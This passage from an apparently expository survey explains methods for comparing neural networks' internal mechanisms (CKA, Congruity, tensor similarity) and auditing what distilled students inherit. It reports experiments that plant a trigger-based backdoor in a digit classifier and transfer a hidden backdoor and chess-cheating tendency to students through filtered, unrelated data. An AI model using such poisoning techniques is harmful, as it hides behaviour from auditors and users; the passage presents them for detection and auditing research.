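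Linear maps can also produce false matches, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed with a deliberately absurd algorithm. The algorithm makes the verb singular if the subject is male and plural if the subject is female, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Pythia-1B does not do this, but one direction in its activations separates male from female subjects, and another controls whether the verb is plural. A linear map can link these directions so that swapping the subject's gender changes the verb, and the algorithm appears to pass. The map was a rotation followed by a linear step on just two coordinates.

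One check is to remove the matched directions and see whether the model gets worse at its normal task. Removing the directions for a supposed "carry the one" variable in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy at two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model could evidently add without those directions, although other components may have compensated.

A test that allows only linear maps can miss a real match if either model stores the information nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists have criticised linear maps as both too permissive and too restrictive.

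#### Holding out tasks and including pairs that should fail

A map that has memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps on IOI prompts with names absent from training, the match failed. The more flexible version of Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment also generalised poorly to held-out tasks. Sadeghi and Becker's test is stricter because they fitted the map on neutral text, which doesn't involve the behaviour being tested. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) restricts the map to a rotation, fits it on one set of concepts, and tests it on others with different word stems. It compares the results with random directions and with a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs.

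Testing on held-out data cannot catch every false match, because a spurious link between two directions can also work on new sentences. The auditor should also run the whole procedure on pairs of models known to differ, such as a trained model and one with random weights.

Athanasiadis and colleagues built a test to detect when models rely on different cues. For each real image, they generate a noise image that the first network represents almost identically at the stitching layer. They train the stitch on these noise images, using the second network's responses to them as the targets. If the second network depends on a cue that the first ignores, it will respond differently to the real image and the noise. The stitch then learns the wrong response, and the similarity score on real images falls. This version of stitching distinguished between networks trained on different cues that the ordinary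 method had rated as similar.

To test a proposed pair of heads, the auditor can use the same map to insert heads with a different known function, such as a previous-token head in place of a name mover. If those heads recover as much of the effect as the proposed partner does, the partner's high recovery ratio is not evidence of a match.

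## Comparing two models without interpreting either one

Extracting circuits, pairing their components and swapping activations takes a lot of work. Researchers have also looked for a single score that measures how similar two models are internally without interpreting either one. Some scores use activations, one uses altered copies of the models, and one uses only the weights. A high score means something different in each case.

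### Similar representations

The usual starting point is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. A researcher runs both models on the same examples and records one layer of each in a table, with a row for each example and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's average, call the tables X and Y. Then

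linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is large when neurons in one model vary together with neurons in the other. The same number also comes from a comparison of examples: measure how similar every pair of examples is in each model's activations, then check how well the two sets of similarities agree. The layers can therefore have different widths, and nobody has to pair their neurons. The score runs from 0 to 1.

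Across the four possible inputs, the gates of the XOR circuits P and Q have a CKA of 0.2, which correctly suggests that they carry different information. Swapping the order of P's gates leaves the CKA with the original P at 1. But if P's "A or B" gate outputs ten times as much and the next step divides by ten, the CKA with the original drops to 0.75, even though the circuit computes exactly what it did before.

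A CKA score generally stays the same if a layer's activations are rotated, which includes reordering the neurons, or if they are all scaled by the same factor. It can change if neurons are scaled by different factors. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a score unaffected by every reversible linear transformation could not distinguish between layers with at least as many neurons as there are examples. With 1,000 prompts and layers of 4,096 neurons, such a score would generally rate any two layers as identical. CKA correctly matched layers between networks with different random initialisations and widths where older measures failed.

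A low CKA, however, is weak evidence of a difference. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that representing the same function does not guarantee two networks a high CKA, because duplicated or unequally scaled features change the score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment that reduced the CKA of two identical representations to almost zero by moving one example in one of them, which did not affect how well that representation separated the classes.

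High scores can also be misleading or hard to interpret. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the usual CKA estimator inflates scores when there are few examples, though an unbiased version corrects this. Athanasiadis and colleagues say that the scores have no intuitive meaning, so nobody can say what a CKA of 0.9 implies for behaviour.

### Two kinds of digit classifier with the same CKA

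In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained networks that CKA would fail to distinguish. They trained 20 small networks to recognise handwritten digits in the normal way, and another 20 with an extra objective that made neurons with the same preferred digit respond alike, which turned many neurons into specialists. Both groups were about 98% accurate.

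The researchers also compared the networks by what they call the encoding manifold, a cloud of points in which each point is a neuron, positioned by its responses to the images. Two networks score highly if their clouds have similar shapes.

| Measure | Normal networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| CKA with normal networks | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Encoding similarity to normal networks | 0.958 | 0.502 |
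| Overlap between the neurons used for different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% |

CKA could not detect the change because it depends on the similarities between images, which can stay the same even when individual neurons change what they respond to. For example, a rotation can turn neurons that respond to several digits into neurons that each respond to one, without changing the distance between any two images.

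The networks organise their computation differently, but the evidence that they compute differently in a stronger sense is modest. Even in the specialised networks, the neurons used for different digits overlapped considerably. The difference on blurred images was significant only when averaged over several levels of blur. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that the extra objective changed both the neurons' responses and their connections, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. No one has checked encoding similarity against circuits known to differ.

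In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons was enough to reach near-maximum CKA with the whole population. An auditor who compares whole layers could therefore easily miss a small unsafe circuit, because most of the score may come from other neurons.

### Interpretive equivalence

Sun and Toneva begin by defining what it means for two algorithms to be the same. An interpretation describes the algorithm a model uses, and an implementation is any model that fits the description. Two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. For example, "sort the list, then check it" and "put the list in order, then check it" are equivalent because exactly the same models fit both.

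The definition compares whole families of models because circuits and algorithms do not correspond one to one. It also needs a fixed level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that without one, the definition would only require two models to have the same outputs, since an interpretation could be as vague as "gives the right answer".

Nobody can list all the implementations of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva sample some. If a component has no effect on the behaviour, altering it should produce a new model that still uses the same algorithm. Their method, Congruity, repeats three steps n times, with a counter s that starts at 0:

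1. Make two variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit.
2. Take a variant of model 1 and measure its distance to the other variant of model 1 and to a variant of model 2. If its own sibling is at least as close, add 1 to s.
3. Do the same for a variant of model 2.

To measure the distance, they find the linear map that best turns one variant's activations, from all layers together, into the other's. The map may not magnify the activations. They do this in both directions and use the larger error. The final score is

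congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Here are four invented results for n = 100:

| Model 1's sibling closer | Model 2's sibling closer | s/n | Congruity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 50 times | 1 | 1 |
| 80 times | 70 times | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 times | 100 times | 2 | 0 |
| 100 times | 0 times | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, a variant's sibling is closer only half the time, so the activations don't show which model the variant came from. In the third row, the sibling is always closer, so the two families are easy to tell apart.

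The last row is a false match. It could occur if model 1's variants were almost identical to one another and model 2's variants were scattered widely around them. Each of model 2's variants would then be closer to model 1's variants than to model 2's other variant. The two families are clearly different, but the two counts average out, giving a score of 1. An auditor should therefore report both counts as well as the score.

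### How well Congruity works

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on their six hand-built procedures for checking a list of numbers. Each procedure had 100 variants, with 2 to 6 layers and 2 to 8 attention heads per layer. Congruity was high between variants of the same procedure. Between different procedures, it averaged 0.43 among the four that sort and 0.01 between those four and the two that look for duplicates. The intermediate value makes sense because the sorting procedures share their first step but check the result differently. For example, one tests whether neighbouring numbers are equally spaced, and another tests whether odd and even numbers alternate.

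This is good evidence that the score can distinguish algorithms even when architectures vary, but it does not test the step of making variants by altering unused components. For the six procedures, the researchers instead trained new networks to respond to interventions as the hand-built ones did, which ensured much more directly that the new networks used the right algorithm.

The second test used the IOI task, which the GPT-2 and Pythia models solve with different circuits. For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by replacing the outputs of heads outside the known circuit with their outputs on a prompt with the two names swapped. They compared activations on 200 IOI sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two sets of variants and 0.13 between them.

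Pythia-160M scored higher than expected with GPT-2 medium, as did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that the name-mover heads may have similar representations, but they do not settle on a cause.

The averages match what researchers already believed about the circuits, but they could have another explanation. The Pythia models share their training data and much of their design, as do the GPT-2 models, so activations might be more alike within each family even if every model solved IOI in the same way. To rule this out, researchers would need to test models from different families that share an algorithm, or models from one family that use different algorithms.

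Scores are also hard to compare between experiments. When Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 labels parts of speech with how it predicts ordinary text, congruity was 0.48 across all tokens. That is higher than the average among the four sorting procedures, even though the two tasks have much less in common than those procedures do. Sun and Toneva instead relied on differences from this baseline, and found that congruity was significantly higher for full stops, question marks and closing brackets, which depend heavily on syntax.

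#### It still needs circuit discovery

To use congruity, researchers must know which heads can safely be altered, but they don't need to work out what those heads do. The circuits therefore have to be located first. For the IOI test, other researchers had already located them.

Sun and Toneva reply that it needs only a list of unimportant components, which is much easier to find than a minimal circuit. Attribution patching can produce this list quickly. But a component can look unimportant only because another one does the same job, as with the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. If an auditor's variants altered the backup for an unsafe circuit, the comparison would leave out a mechanism that further training could bring into use.

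#### What the proofs add

Two bounds relate the similarity of representations to the equivalence of interpretations. Both use a distance between interpretations, which is found by measuring how far each implementation of one interpretation is from the nearest implementation of the other, then taking the largest of these values.

The upper bound on this distance is the sum of the distance between the models' representations, the spread among each interpretation's implementations, and an allowance for imprecision. Similar representations therefore guarantee similar interpretations only if the implementations of each interpretation vary little.

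The lower bound implies that if the representations differ by more than the allowance, the interpretations must differ too. This minimum difference is smaller if small changes to a circuit can produce large changes in its representations.

The proofs assume that the two models' outputs differ by a limited amount and that modifying a circuit changes the representations at most in proportion. The distance between implementations must depend only on quantities that can be approximately determined from the representations. The upper bound also requires that the first model's architecture can implement the second interpretation with suitable representations. The most demanding assumption is that, at every layer, a linear map can approximately predict the output from the representation and the representation from the output. Early layers usually haven't computed the answer yet, so the prediction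 errors there may be large, and the allowance grows with those errors.

The lower bound can't show that two interpretations differ, because it is never above zero. This follows from a lemma in the paper's appendix, which shows that, under the same assumptions, the distance between representations never exceeds the allowance. The evidence for Congruity therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

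### Tensor similarity

CKA and Congruity both depend on the inputs that the researcher chooses, so they can miss a mechanism that none of those inputs activates. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, avoid this by comparing weights. Their method, tensor similarity, works only for networks built from additions and multiplications.

The basic unit is a bilinear layer. An ordinary MLP block puts each neuron's input through a fixed nonlinear function. A bilinear layer computes two linear functions of the input and multiplies them:

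output = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

Here x is the input, L, R and D are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each output is a weighted sum of products of two entries of x, so a table of coefficients describes it completely. The tables for all the outputs form a three-dimensional array called the weight tensor.

The same function can have several tables. Suppose one network computes x₁ × x₂ and another computes x₂ × x₁. The first network's table has a coefficient of 1 in row 1, column 2, and the second's has it in row 2, column 1. The tables have no nonzero entry in common, so their cosine similarity is 0 even though the functions are identical. Symmetrisation solves this by averaging each entry with its mirror image across the diagonal. Both tables then have 0.5 in each of the two places, and their similarity is 1. For a single layer, two symmetrised tables are equal if and only if the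 functions are.

#### Averaging over all inputs

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues then weight the tables so that the score has a meaning in terms of outputs. For two single-layer networks f and g, it is

similarity = E[f(x) · g(x)] / √(E[f(x) · f(x)] × E[g(x) · g(x)])

where E is the average over inputs whose entries are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This choice of weights is the Gaussian metric. Because the outputs are polynomials, a formula gives the averages exactly from the weights, and nobody needs to generate any inputs.

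Suppose f = x₁x₂ and g = x₁x₂ + 0.5x₃², where x₃ is a pixel that is always 0 in the test images, so the two networks give the same outputs on all of them. But the averages of f² and fg are both 1, while the average of g² is 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75. The similarity score is therefore 1/√1.75, or about 0.76, which reflects the extra term even though the test images never activate it.

A score of exactly 1 guarantees that one function is a positive multiple of the other on every input. Two such classifiers always choose the same answer, though one may be more confident. A score just below 1 does not guarantee this. If the extra term in g is 0.05x₃² instead, the similarity rises to 0.996, but the term still adds 5 to the output when x₃ = 10. An auditor should worry most about this case, because a backdoor is meant to have a large effect on a few unusual inputs.

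The full weight tensors of deeper networks are far too large to store, so the method works through the layers one at a time and symmetrises each separately. A score of 1 still means the functions are proportional, but two deep networks can compute the same function and have a low score. For example, (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄) are equal, but the layer-by-layer calculation gives them a similarity of 0 because their first layers compute different products.

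#### Detecting a backdoor without its trigger

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer bilinear network to recognise house-number digits in street photographs. They then continued training after adding a small black diamond to the corner of 10% of the images and labelling those images as 9. The network learned to classify 96% of images with the diamond as 9. Its accuracy on clean images was 85% on the training set and 81% on the test set, so ordinary performance did not reveal the attack.

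They saved versions of the network before and after adding the backdoor. For each measure, they calculated the average similarity between versions from the same period, minus the average between versions from different periods. A larger gap is a clearer sign of change.

| What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
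| Weight tensors | 0.24 |
| Weight tensors, digit 9 only | 0.43 |

Outputs on images with the diamond gave the clearest sign, but using them requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity can be computed without knowing the trigger or having any images. The result for digit 9 uses only the part of the tensor that produces the output for 9. An auditor would not know in advance to single out 9, but could check all ten digits.

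Any further training changes a network, so a gap of 0.24 doesn't by itself indicate a backdoor. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a network on the digits 0 to 8, added 9, continued on the same data as a control, removed 9, and added it again. In the part of the tensor for digit 9, the versions trained after 9 was removed resembled those from before it was first added, while the control versions resembled those trained just before them. Tensor similarity therefore responded to what the network had learned, not just to additional training. It still would not show whether a change was harmful, and an auditor would need a trusted earlier version to compare against.

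#### Changes that accuracy does not show

Grokking occurs when a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear layer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Tensor similarity between versions saved during training showed three periods: the initial state, memorisation, and the final solution. The network kept reorganising after its accuracy on new examples reached 100%, and the frequencies it used for the calculation settled only near the end of training. An auditor relying on accuracy would have concluded too early that the mechanism was complete.

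The largest model tested was a language model with two attention layers and about 2.9 million parameters. It had no MLP blocks and replaced the usual attention formula with products of linear functions. Across 101 saved versions, the other measures separated only the earliest from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several distinct periods with sharp transitions. The experiment doesn't establish which mechanisms changed at those transitions, so it is better evidence that the calculation works on small transformers than that it finds meaningful changes in them.

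#### Why it does not work on ordinary transformers

Standard transformers use functions that are not polynomials, such as the softmax that turns attention scores into proportions and the nonlinear functions in MLP blocks, so no finite table of coefficients describes the whole network. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that bilinear transformers perform about as well as standard ones, but an auditor can use the method only if the developer has chosen the bilinear design.

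Covering all inputs also has a drawback, because random numbers look nothing like photographs or sentences. In a small experiment with nine kinds of input, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs for eight of them. For the ninth, in which one of the four inputs was always −10, the correlation was 0.61. Many weights had little influence on the outputs for that kind of input but still counted in the score. Two networks could therefore get a low similarity score because they differ on inputs nobody will ever use.

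Even a perfect score doesn't show that two models use the same algorithm. A network can compute x₁x₂ with one multiplication or as ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4, which takes two squares and a subtraction. Both versions have the same symmetrised table and a similarity of 1, but their intermediate steps are different. This difference doesn't matter to an auditor who only needs to know whether the models will ever behave differently, but it does matter if the models will be trained further, since the same update could affect the two procedures differently.

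| Method | Access needed | Model types | What a high score supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Activations on shared inputs | Any | The layers arrange these inputs in similar ways | What individual neurons do, small circuits, and behaviour on other inputs |
| Encoding similarity | Activations on shared inputs | Any, if the researcher can define its neurons | The neurons have a similar variety of responses | Which neurons affect the output, and how they connect |
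| Congruity | Activations, a list of unimportant components, and the ability to alter them | Any; tested on small hand-designed transformers, GPT-2 and Pythia | The activations do not distinguish the two families of variants, which suggests a shared algorithm | Backup mechanisms, mechanisms the inputs do not activate, and differences hidden when the two counts average out |
| Tensor similarity | All the weights, but no data | Bilinear and similar polynomial networks | At exactly 1, proportional outputs on every input; below 1, similar outputs on average over random inputs | Rare but large differences, and different algorithms for the same function |

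## Checking what a distilled model inherited from its teacher

Standard distillation trains the student to minimise the KL divergence between the teacher's next-token probabilities and its own, so any mechanism that reproduces the teacher's probabilities on the training text does equally well. The student may also be too shallow for a computation that takes the teacher many layers. And if a behaviour is rare in the training text, the student can fail to learn it with little effect on the loss.

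For each mechanism found in the teacher, an auditor should distinguish four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened in the student | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in place | The expected component does the same job | Patching that component has the same effect as in the teacher |
| Moved | A component somewhere else does the same job | A search of the whole student finds a candidate, and patching confirms it |
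| Replaced | The student shows the behaviour but computes it differently | The behaviour survives, but no component does the teacher's job |
| Lost | The student has neither the mechanism nor a substitute | The behaviour is gone, and further training restores it no faster than in a model that never had it |

If the student started with layers copied from the teacher, the "expected" component is the copy. Otherwise, relative depth is a rough guide to which component to expect. The test for a lost mechanism involves further training because a model can stop showing a behaviour and still keep most of the mechanism behind it.

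### GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

DistilGPT-2 has six layers, half as many as GPT-2 small, and the same number of heads per layer. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, October 2026) examined what happened to the IOI and greater-than circuits, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts for each.

The student, DistilGPT-2, cannot do the IOI task. It gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 35.2% of prompts, compared with 94.8% for its teacher, GPT-2. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the student is systematically wrong. The average logit difference was −0.47 for the student and 2.94 for the teacher. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, but did not test, that the student gives a higher logit to whichever name appears twice in the prompt.

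They also calculated how much each layer adds directly to the logit difference. The largest contribution was 2.74 in the teacher, from layer 9, and 0.017 in the student.

Next, they looked for student heads that might have taken over from the name movers. They compared the attention patterns of five teacher name movers with those of the 20 student components that contributed most to the output. Student head 1.6 was the best match for three of the five, with correlations of 0.44, 0.65 and 0.78. But a name mover has to attend more to the indirect object than to the subject, and none of the matched heads did. In two of its three matches, head 1.6's preference for the right name was −15% and −21% of the teacher head's, which suggests that it slightly favoured the wrong name. The paper has no figure for the match with the correlation of 0.78. An auditor who relied on attention patterns would have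 wrongly reported that a name mover had survived.

DistilGPT-2 did much better on the greater-than task, putting 75.0% of its probability on valid end years. GPT-2 put 85.5% on them, so the student recovered 87.7% of the teacher's score. The largest direct contributions came from layer 9 in the teacher, including head 9.1, and from layer 4 in the student, including head 4.1. The two heads' attention patterns had an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation moved the teacher's comparison head from layer 9 to layer 4.

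That conclusion goes further than the evidence. They never patched head 4.1, and the name-mover search had just shown that heads with similar attention can do different things. The label "comparison head" is also doubtful, because in GPT-2 the MLP blocks do the comparing and head 9.1 only brings them the start year. The correlation is good evidence that the student looks up the start year the same way its teacher does, but not that it compares years the same way.

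#### Which layers to compare

The measured similarity of the two models' late layers depends heavily on how the layers are paired. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found a late-layer CKA of 0.314 when they paired layers with the same number and 0.790 when they paired layers at the same relative depth. An auditor who paired layers only by number would conclude that the student's late layers had little in common with the teacher's.

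The same problem weakens part of the IOI analysis. The researchers patched only the seven student heads that share a layer and head number with a head in the teacher's circuit, and treated the teacher's heads in layers 6 to 11 as having no counterpart. But if the student's layer 4 corresponds to the teacher's layer 9, most of those seven were the wrong heads to test. The student's failure at the task and the near-zero contributions from every layer are better evidence that the mechanism is lost. No one has tested how quickly DistilGPT-2 would relearn the task.

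#### Moved or copied?

DistilGPT-2's developers initialised it from every other layer of GPT-2 rather than from random weights, so its head 4.1 may be a copy of GPT-2's head 9.1 that stayed in its initial position during training.

Earlier results from the same two models support this. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, studied a task in which the model continues a number sequence hidden among other words ("Van done in 1. Hat done in 2"). They matched three teacher heads with student heads by function: 4.4 with 2.4, 7.11 with 3.11, and 9.1 with 4.1. Each pair shares the same head number within its layer. With 12 heads per layer, that would happen by chance once in 1,728 cases. Most likely, the student's layers 2, 3 and 4 began as copies of the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9, which is roughly every other layer. If so, the student inherited the greater-than head from the teacher,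 and only the head's layer number changed.

This could also explain why one circuit survived and the other did not. Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit within the student's depth. But removing half the layers also removed some of the IOI circuit's heads before distillation began, and that circuit needs several groups of heads to work in sequence. The existing evidence covers only one pair of models and two tasks, so it can't separate the two explanations. Distilling several students from different sets of layers, and one from random weights, would help.

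General performance measures would not have shown which circuit was missing. DistilGPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 52% higher than GPT-2's on a set of children's stories. This shows that DistilGPT-2 is the weaker model, but not that it mostly kept one skill and lost another.

### Students that depend on fewer components

Haskins and Adams also measured how much each model relies on its matched heads. They ablated one head at a time, replacing its output with its average output on corrupted prompts, and recorded how much this reduced the logit difference between the correct next number and the last number in the prompt. Before ablation, that difference was 6.11 in GPT-2 and 3.75 in DistilGPT-2. The figures in brackets below are the percentages converted back to logits.

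| Job | Heads (teacher, student) | Fall in the teacher | Fall in the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the numbers | 4.4, 2.4 | 33.2% (2.0) | 87.7% (3.3) |
| Carry them to the last token | 7.11, 3.11 | 41.6% (2.5) | 72.8% (2.7) |
| Find the next number | 9.1, 4.1 | 34.9% (2.1) | 77.6% (2.9) |

The student depends more on all three heads, but the percentages exaggerate the difference because the student's score was lower to begin with. In logits, the heads that carry the numbers matter almost equally in the two models.

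The pattern also appears in other models. Ablating a component lowered performance by an average of 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT-2, 6.3% in BERT and 16.9% in DistilBERT, and 0.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2% in Minitron. Minitron is a 4-billion-parameter model that Nvidia pruned and distilled from Llama-3.1-8B. The average drop was 4.0, 2.7 and 2.6 times as large in the students as in their teachers. Each student has half as many layers as its teacher, so spreading the same work over half as many components would only roughly double the average. The students therefore seem to concentrate the work more than their size requires, though the Llama figures are uncertain enough to allow a ratio below 2.

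Haskins and Adams found no student head like teacher head 1.5, which attends to earlier numbers and repeated words, even though ablating that head reduced the teacher's performance by 27.8%. They also concluded that the student's layer 4 MLP block had merged the teacher's blocks in layers 9 and 10, because it resembled both, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69. But the teacher's two blocks may also resemble each other, in which case a copy of either would look like a merger. Ablating the student's block and checking whether both functions are lost would be a better test.

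For an auditor, concentration is partly good news. An unsafe mechanism with fewer backups is easier to find by ablation and easier to disable.

#### A score for alignment

Haskins and Adams propose a single score for how closely a student's components match its teacher's on a task. They first give each component an influence, I, by dividing the damage from ablating it by the largest damage from ablating any component in that model. They then pair each teacher component with the most similar student component of the same type, allowing several teacher components to share a partner. The score is

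alignment = average of S × (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

where S is the similarity of a pair's activations and I_T and I_S are the influences of the teacher and student components. Suppose one pair has a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.8 and 0.6, and another has a similarity of 0.5 and equal influences. The pairs contribute 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the alignment is 0.61.

On the number task, alignment was 0.978 for the Llama pair, 0.945 for the GPT-2 pair and 0.887 for the BERT pair. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, scored 0.765.

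GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 had an alignment score of 0.918 on IOI, even though the student fails the task. The score is high because it gives every teacher component equal weight, and most components have little influence in either model. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in total. If its three name movers went from perfect matches to no match, the average would fall by only 3/156, or about 0.02. The score can therefore stay high when the student has lost an entire circuit, so an auditor should calculate it only over the circuit's components.

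### Training a student to copy a circuit

A developer who wants the student to use the teacher's mechanism can add that to the training objective. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the teacher and the 1B and 3B versions as students:

1. Find the attention heads that matter for a task in each model.
2. Pair each student head with the teacher head whose removal has the most similar effect on performance.
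3. Train only the student's circuit heads, which make up 11 to 15% of its heads, on the loss below.

loss = task loss + λ × sum of (1 − CKA) over the paired heads

The task loss rewards giving the teacher's answers, the second term rewards similar activations, and λ sets the balance between them.

The two tasks were the entity tracking task that Prakash and colleagues had studied and a theory of mind task. In the second, for example, Tom moves Sarah's book while she is out of the room, and the model is asked where Sarah thinks the book is. The table shows the 3B student's accuracy.

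| Training | Entity tracking | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Same, plus CKA between whole layers | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Same, plus CKA between paired heads | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Same, plus CKA between randomly paired heads | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| The teacher itself | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Wadhwa and colleagues tested the 1B student on new entity-tracking prompts to check whether it had copied the teacher's mechanism, since higher accuracy alone doesn't show this. The average CKA between paired heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on answers alone, but this is weak evidence because the training rewarded CKA directly. Two other results are more convincing. The three student heads paired with the teacher's strongest object-fetching heads went from putting 37%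 of their attention on the right object to 56%, compared with 44% after training on answers alone. The rank correlation between the patching effects of paired heads rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 for answers alone. The roles of the student's heads had come to match those of the teacher's heads in part, but far from completely.

The pairing rule is crude because two heads can matter equally but have different functions. It also measures the teacher's drop in accuracy from the student's starting accuracy instead of the teacher's own. If the student starts at 0.72 and the teacher at 0.85, a student head with no effect would pair best with a teacher head whose removal lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points. The poor results from random pairing show that the rule finds something useful, but an auditor would still want to patch each pair. The method also requires a known circuit and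 doesn't prevent the student from inheriting other mechanisms.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can acquire a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes their experiment. A researcher gives the teacher a trait, such as a love of cats, and has it answer unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. The researcher then fine-tunes a student on those answers and asks it about the trait. The student often shares the teacher's trait, even when the researcher has filtered every reference to it out of the answers.

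In the original experiments, the trait passed between copies of the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues offered the theoretical explanation that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. This suggested that a shared initialisation might be necessary for the trait to pass.

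Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it isn't. They trained small Pythia models on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal and counted the runs in which the student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column shows the median gain over a matched control in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
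|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Traits also passed between Pythia and OLMo, another family of open models. A shared initialisation makes transfer much stronger in Pythia, but transfer can happen without one. The strongest transfers between different models often followed long training that also made the student worse at predicting text.

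Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities, as in ordinary distillation, and found no consistent advantage to using the same model as teacher and student. A related experiment kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. In that experiment, leaving animal names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer. Much of the trait therefore passed through the probabilities of the animal names, which filtering the text does not remove.

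#### A direction that carries the trait

Some of this work traces the inherited trait in the models' activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how an instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations, and how training on numbers the teacher wrote under that instruction shifted the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions. When the researchers removed the teacher's direction from its activations while it wrote the numbers, students trained on them acquired almost none of the preference. When they reset the student's activations along its learned direction to their original values, more than half of the preference disappeared.

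In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher its trait by adding a steering vector at chosen layers. The student's activations shifted along the same vector, mostly at the layers steered in the teacher. When they steered later layers, the student's shift also moved later. This is the clearest case of a student inheriting a mechanism at the same layers as its teacher, although the mechanism is a single direction and not a circuit.

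The results conflict on when this happens. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that students of steered teachers imitate the steering vector but students of prompted teachers do not. Blank and colleagues, however, found an aligned direction with prompted teachers too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, but Morgulis and Hewitt, and Tang and colleagues, also produced it by training all the weights.

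A single direction may not explain more complex traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best steering vector they found reached 48.8%, but it failed completely on counts higher than those in its training data, where the student still got 11.1% right.

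The researchers also transferred a backdoor. The teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a female name. After training only on the teacher's number sequences, the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another experiment, the researchers steered a teacher to cheat at chess, and its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In each of these experiments, teacher and student came from the same base model. Letter counting did not transfer when the researchers tried to pass it to a model from another family.

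### Leaving an unwanted capability behind

Developers may also want to keep a student from inheriting a capability. Unlearning trains a model to stop showing a capability, but a little further training often brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) examines whether distilling the model after unlearning removes the capability more thoroughly.

Their first experiment shows that matching outputs can reveal little about what a student has inherited. They trained one model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English only. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both came to match the oracle almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model learned it quickly, while the other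 learned about as slowly as the oracle. The first student had evidently kept much of what the bilingual model had learned about Korean. The results were similar when the unwanted capability was multiplication and division instead of Korean.

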